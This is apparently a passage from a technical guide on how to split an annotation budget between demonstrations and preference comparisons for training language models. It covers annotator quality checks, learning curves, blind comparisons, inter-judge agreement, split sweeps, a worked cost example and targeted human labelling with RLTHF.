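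Comparisons are especially hard to check, because an annotator who disagrees with the checker may just have different tastes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) considered annotators who judge some pairs carefully and guess on the rest. On three of their four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to tell a careful annotator from a careless one with reasonable confidence. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to redo between a tenth and a half of the work to check everyone weekly.

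They suggest a cheaper check, which is to show annotators some pairs twice. If an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully, the chance of getting the same label both times is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful annotators who change their minds. With $\delta = 0.1$, someone who is always careful repeats 95% of their labels, and someone who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 86%. This needs no expert, but it tests only attention. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass.

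Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, which is why Meta kept buying new ones for Llama 2. None of these studies measures how quickly this happens. A team can get some idea by testing whether its reward model is less accurate on pairs from the latest version of the model than on older pairs.

A fuller price for one usable example is

$$c_{\text{full}} = \frac{m\,c + q}{u} + \frac{F}{n}$$

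Here $m$ is the number of people who work on each example, $c$ is each person's pay per example, $q$ is the cost of checking each example, and $u$ is the share of examples that are still usable when training starts. $F$ is the one-off cost of recruiting and training annotators, spread over $n$ usable examples.

### Gain per dollar at the end of the pipeline

Let $S(d,p)$ be the finished model's score with $d$ demonstrations and $p$ comparisons, and let $c_d$ and $c_p$ be their full prices. The team tries a block of $k$ more demonstrations and, separately, a block of $j$ more comparisons, and compares

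$$\frac{S(d+k,\,p) - S(d,\,p)}{k\,c_d} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{S(d,\,p+j) - S(d,\,p)}{j\,c_p}$$

A team should spend its next dollar on whichever type of data, SFT or preference, brings the larger return per dollar. It should measure that return on the finished model, after preference tuning and any reinforcement learning. If a batch of demonstrations adds three points after SFT but only one to the finished model, its return is one point.

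Wang and colleagues point out that changing the split between demonstrations and comparisons usually means rerunning the later training stages. If new demonstrations change the model so much that the team has to replace its old comparisons, the cost of replacing them is part of the cost of the demonstrations.

A team can use the same rule to decide whether to buy data from people or from models. Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic preference data that cost the same. $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones about helpfulness. At every budget where they tried both, from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. However, the benefits of synthetic data levelled off within a few hundred dollars of spending, probably because a single small model had written all of it.

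Human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness only at a budget of $13,000, and then for only two of the three models. It did not do so on summarisation for any model. The win rates came from a model judge, which may favour synthetic data, and the datasets differed in their answers as well as their labels. Still, human comparisons would have to be far better or far cheaper to beat synthetic ones at small budgets on tasks like these.

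### A learning curve from the demonstrations already bought

The cheapest test, which needs no new data, is to train three copies of the model on a random quarter, a random half and all of the team's demonstrations, then put each copy through the rest of the pipeline. The team should score each skill separately, because an average can hide improvement in coding if five other skills stay flat.

If going from half the demonstrations to all of them raised scores about as much as going from a quarter to half, doubling the set again will probably bring a similar gain, but the team would have to buy as many demonstrations as it already has. If scores level off, more demonstrations of the same kind probably won't help, though harder prompts or better writers still might. If scores fall, the team should check for bad examples or too much training before buying anything. It should also train longer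 on the smaller sets, in case the larger ones help only because they involve more training.

A very small pilot can mislead. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on human summarisation data, its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 examples. It recovered to 42% with 6,000 examples and reached 53% with 12,000. A team that had bought only a few hundred examples would have concluded that the data was harmful. The team would still have been right to give up on it here, because synthetic data did better for a few hundred dollars.

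### A blind comparison with the annotators

The next test is whether the model already writes as well as the people it is learning from. The team sets aside some prompts and human answers that the model has never seen, has the model answer the same prompts, and asks judges who wrote neither answer to choose the better one. The judges see each pair in random order, without knowing which answer is the model's. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

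If the model wins a share $w$ of $n$ comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w\,(1-w)}{n}}$$

| Number of comparisons | Margin of error when the two are level |
|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points either way |
| 180 | 7 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

If the Llama 2 team had divided its 180 answers among six skills, the margin of error on each would have been 18 points, which is too wide for any useful conclusion about parity.

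A team that wants to show the model is nearly as good as its annotators should decide in advance what "nearly" means. Suppose it requires the whole margin of error around the model's win rate against them to lie above 45%. A model exactly as good as the annotators would pass this test only about half the time with 400 comparisons, and would need about 785 for an 80% chance of passing.

If judges clearly prefer the annotators' answers to the model's on a skill, the annotators can still teach the model something there. If judges rate the two about equally, more answers from the same people to similar prompts will probably add little. The judges also have to be able to spot mistakes, because both people and models can prefer a well-presented wrong answer, as the tests of LIMA and the ChatGPT imitators showed.

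### Choosing the best of several answers

Comparisons work best when the model sometimes writes a much better answer than usual and the judge can recognise it. A team can test this by having the model write eight answers to each prompt, asking a judge to pick one, and comparing that answer with one chosen at random. Someone other than the judge, or an automatic check, has to score the two answers. Otherwise the team may only be measuring how well the answers exploit the judge's mistakes, as happens in over-optimisation.

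Where a program can check answers, the team can also find out whether the limit is the model or the judge. Here are three invented results for a model that solves 40% of problems in one attempt:

| At least one of eight attempts is right | The judge's choice is right | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | The model can do better than it usually does and the judge can tell, so comparisons should help |
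| 75% | 45% | The good answers exist but the judge misses them, so improve the judging first |
| 44% | 43% | There are few better answers to find, so buy demonstrations |

In the first two cases, an automatic check that works this well could supply the reward for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the team might not need to buy any comparisons for that skill.

### Agreement among judges

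Next, two people should label the same pairs independently, by skill, with a model judge labelling them too. If two annotators are equally reliable, make independent mistakes and agree on a share $a$ of the pairs, the number of labels needed for the same amount of evidence is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2a-1}$$

This is 1.7 at 80% agreement and 5 at 60%, so each label is worth about a third as much at the lower rate. Agreement of 50% is no better than chance.

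Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team agreed with each other on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of 50 summarisation comparisons. The model judge agreed with the two people on 72% and 76% of the helpfulness pairs, and on 78% and 66% of the summarisation pairs. With 50 pairs, each figure could be off by more than ten points, so most of the differences between the people and the model are too small to interpret.

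Raw agreement can also flatter the judges when one side wins most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_{\text{chance}}}{1 - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

On helpfulness, the model judge and a second model agreed 84% of the time, more often than the two people did. But their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower, at 0.44 compared with 0.58 for the people. Calculated from kappa and raw agreement, the rate of agreement expected by chance was about 71% for the models and 52% for the people.

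If people agree with each other and the model judge agrees with them about as often, the team can probably get most of its labels from the model. If people agree with each other but not with the model, human labels are worth paying for. If people disagree among themselves, more labels are a poor use of money until the team has written clearer instructions, given annotators time to look things up, or decided whose preferences it wants.

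### A sweep of splits on a small model

The earlier tests show which kind of data is likely to help. To choose how much of each to buy, Wang and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned budget spent on SFT.
2. Choose a tolerance of 5% to 10%, and keep every split that scores within that distance of the best one.
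3. Use the midpoint of the range that remains for the large model, or the nearest split tested if the team wants to stay with one it has tried.

If 25%, 50% and 75% all qualify, the team would spend half the budget on SFT. The midpoint is safer than an edge of the range, or even the best split, because the range can shift a little between the small model and the large one. On larger models, this midpoint rule met the 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases and the 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

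The sweep saves computing time but not annotation. With a budget of 10,000 examples, the all-SFT run needs 10,000 demonstrations and the all-preference run needs 10,000 comparisons, so the team would have to buy twice as much data as it can afford. It can use public or model-written examples instead, or try a smaller budget, but Wang and colleagues found the curves noisy below 5,000 examples. Computing costs much less than annotation. They estimate that training costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example, so 10,000 examples of DPO on their 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $3.

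If the range is wide, the exact split matters little, and the team can choose the one within it that is easiest to organise. A narrow range is a reason to repeat the runs before trusting it. If the ranges for different skills don't overlap, no single split will suit them all, and the team should set a separate one for each. The small model should start from the same stage of training as the large one, because a base model needs demonstrations that an existing assistant may not need.

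### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company is training an assistant for accountants that writes letters to clients, gives tax advice and does calculations. The company has 1,200 demonstrations and 1,200 comparisons, spread evenly over the three skills, and pays its accountants $90 an hour.

A demonstration takes one accountant 20 minutes, which costs $30. A colleague spends four minutes checking it, for another $6, and one in ten fails the check, so each usable demonstration costs $36 ÷ 0.9 = $40. A comparison takes one accountant four minutes, which costs $6, but two accountants judge each pair and the company discards the quarter on which they disagree, so each remaining pair costs $12 ÷ 0.75 = $16. A fifth of those pairs become outdated before training, which raises the cost to $20 per usable pair. A demonstration takes five times as long as a single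 comparison, but a usable one costs only twice as much.

The company then runs the cheap tests:

| Test | Letters | Advice | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score with a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations | 68, 70, 70 | 49, 51, 52 | 30, 35, 40 |
| Model's answer beats an accountant's, out of 100 | 51 | 46 | 22 |
| Score when a judge picks the best of eight answers | 81 | 63 | 43 |
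| Agreement between two accountants | 82% | 68% | 75% |

With 100 blind comparisons per skill, the margin of error is about ten points for letters and advice, so the model could be slightly better or worse than the accountants at either. It is clearly worse at calculations, where the learning curve is still rising and extra attempts rarely produce a better answer. Demonstrations look like the right data to buy for calculations, and comparisons look right for letters. The results for advice are less clear, partly because the accountants often disagree.

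To find out, the company buys a pilot batch of 600 demonstrations and another of 1,200 comparisons. Each batch costs $24,000, or $8,000 per skill. The company then runs the whole training pipeline twice, once with the extra demonstrations and once with the extra comparisons, and tests both models on 1,000 new requests per skill.

| Skill | Score now | With more demonstrations | With more comparisons | Points per $1,000, demonstrations | Points per $1,000, comparisons |
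|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 70 | 70 | 74 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Advice | 52 | 53 | 55 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Calculations | 40 | 44 | 41 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Average | 54.0 | 55.7 | 56.7 | | |

If the company looked only at the average gain, it would spend everything on comparisons. If the gains repeated, another $24,000 spent that way would add eight points across the three skills. Spending the same amount on demonstrations for calculations and on comparisons for the other two skills would add 11 points. The real gains would be somewhat smaller, since returns fall as the datasets grow.

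Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points. The differences between models are more precise because every model answers the same requests. If two models get different results on a tenth of the requests, the margin on the difference is about two points. The choice is clear for letters and calculations, but the two-point lead that comparisons have on advice could be chance. Training runs also vary, so the company should repeat each run before relying on a small gap.

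The company decides to spend $8,000 on demonstrations for calculations and $8,000 on comparisons for letters. It also spends $8,000 on comparisons for advice, but now lets the accountants look up the tax rules while they judge. Demonstrations would then make up 56% of its total spending to date. A sweep on a small model had given a range of 25% to 75% for this share, so the plan passes that check too. The company measures again after this batch before committing the rest of its budget.

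### Signs of moving too early or too late

If a team moves its spending to comparisons too early, the model's answers often grow longer without getting the format or the result right, as in the cold-start experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues. Other signs are that annotators find both answers bad in most pairs, or that the best of eight answers is no better than the first. In either case, the comparisons have no good answers to reinforce. A few hundred demonstrations may be enough to teach a format, but a missing skill can take many more.

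A team that has waited too long to move its spending from demonstrations to comparisons will see two signs. The last doubling of its demonstrations made no difference to the finished model, and judges in blind tests like the model's answers at least as much as those written by annotators. The score after SFT may still be rising at that point, so it is a poor guide to when to move. If the model has also started to give nearly the same answer every time, the team should go back to an earlier saved version before collecting comparisons, so that annotators have different answers to choose between.

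A team that has moved its spending to comparisons can later move it back to demonstrations. A new language, tool, type of task or base model can put the team back where the model rarely produces a good answer. Demonstrations also help when annotators keep seeing the same mistake in both answers, because neither answer gives the model a correct example to learn from. Letting annotators edit the better answer, as Meta did for Llama 3, produces a demonstration and a comparison from the same piece of work. But if the reward model's scores keep rising while people see no improvement, the problem is over-optimisation, and fresh comparisons are a better remedy than demonstrations.

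### Sending only the hard cases to people

A team that buys comparisons can have people label only some of them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first uses GPT-4o to label every pair and trains a reward model on those labels. It then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label. Strongly supported labels are probably right. Labels that the scores strongly contradict are probably backwards, so the method reverses them without human review. People label the pairs ranked near the reversed ones, where mistakes are still common but the correct answer is less obvious.

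The next reward model trains on the human labels and on the model labels most likely to be right. Each human label appears several times so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh them. The cycle then repeats, and the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, this raised the accuracy of the reward model from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it went from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Per human label, the gain was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the first dataset and 5.3 times on the second. Xu and colleagues then trained language models with DPO on the finished datasets and measured how often a model judge preferred their answers to those of the SFT model:

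| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did better than a full set of human labels, perhaps because the method also filtered out noisy pairs. The random labels added much less. Banerjee and colleagues found that simply mixing human and synthetic data rarely beat the better of the two alone, even when 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data. Adding human labels to model labels seems to help most when the human labels correct the model's mistakes.

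At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues collected, having people label 10,000 pairs would cost $6,700. Having GPT-4o label them all and people relabel 6% would cost about $413. The real saving would be smaller, because the relabeled pairs would be hard ones, which take longer to judge. If each of those cost five times the usual price, the total would be about $2,020, still less than a third of $6,700.

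This method may work less well with ordinary annotators. An accuracy of almost 90% is much higher than the roughly 72% that Bai and colleagues reached on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, so the human labels used as the standard were probably unusually consistent. With noisier labels, people would disagree about many of the pairs that look like GPT-4o's mistakes, and paying for another opinion on those pairs would do little to show which response is better. Before adopting the method, a team could have two people label a few hundred of the selected pairs and check whether they agree with each other more often than with the model.
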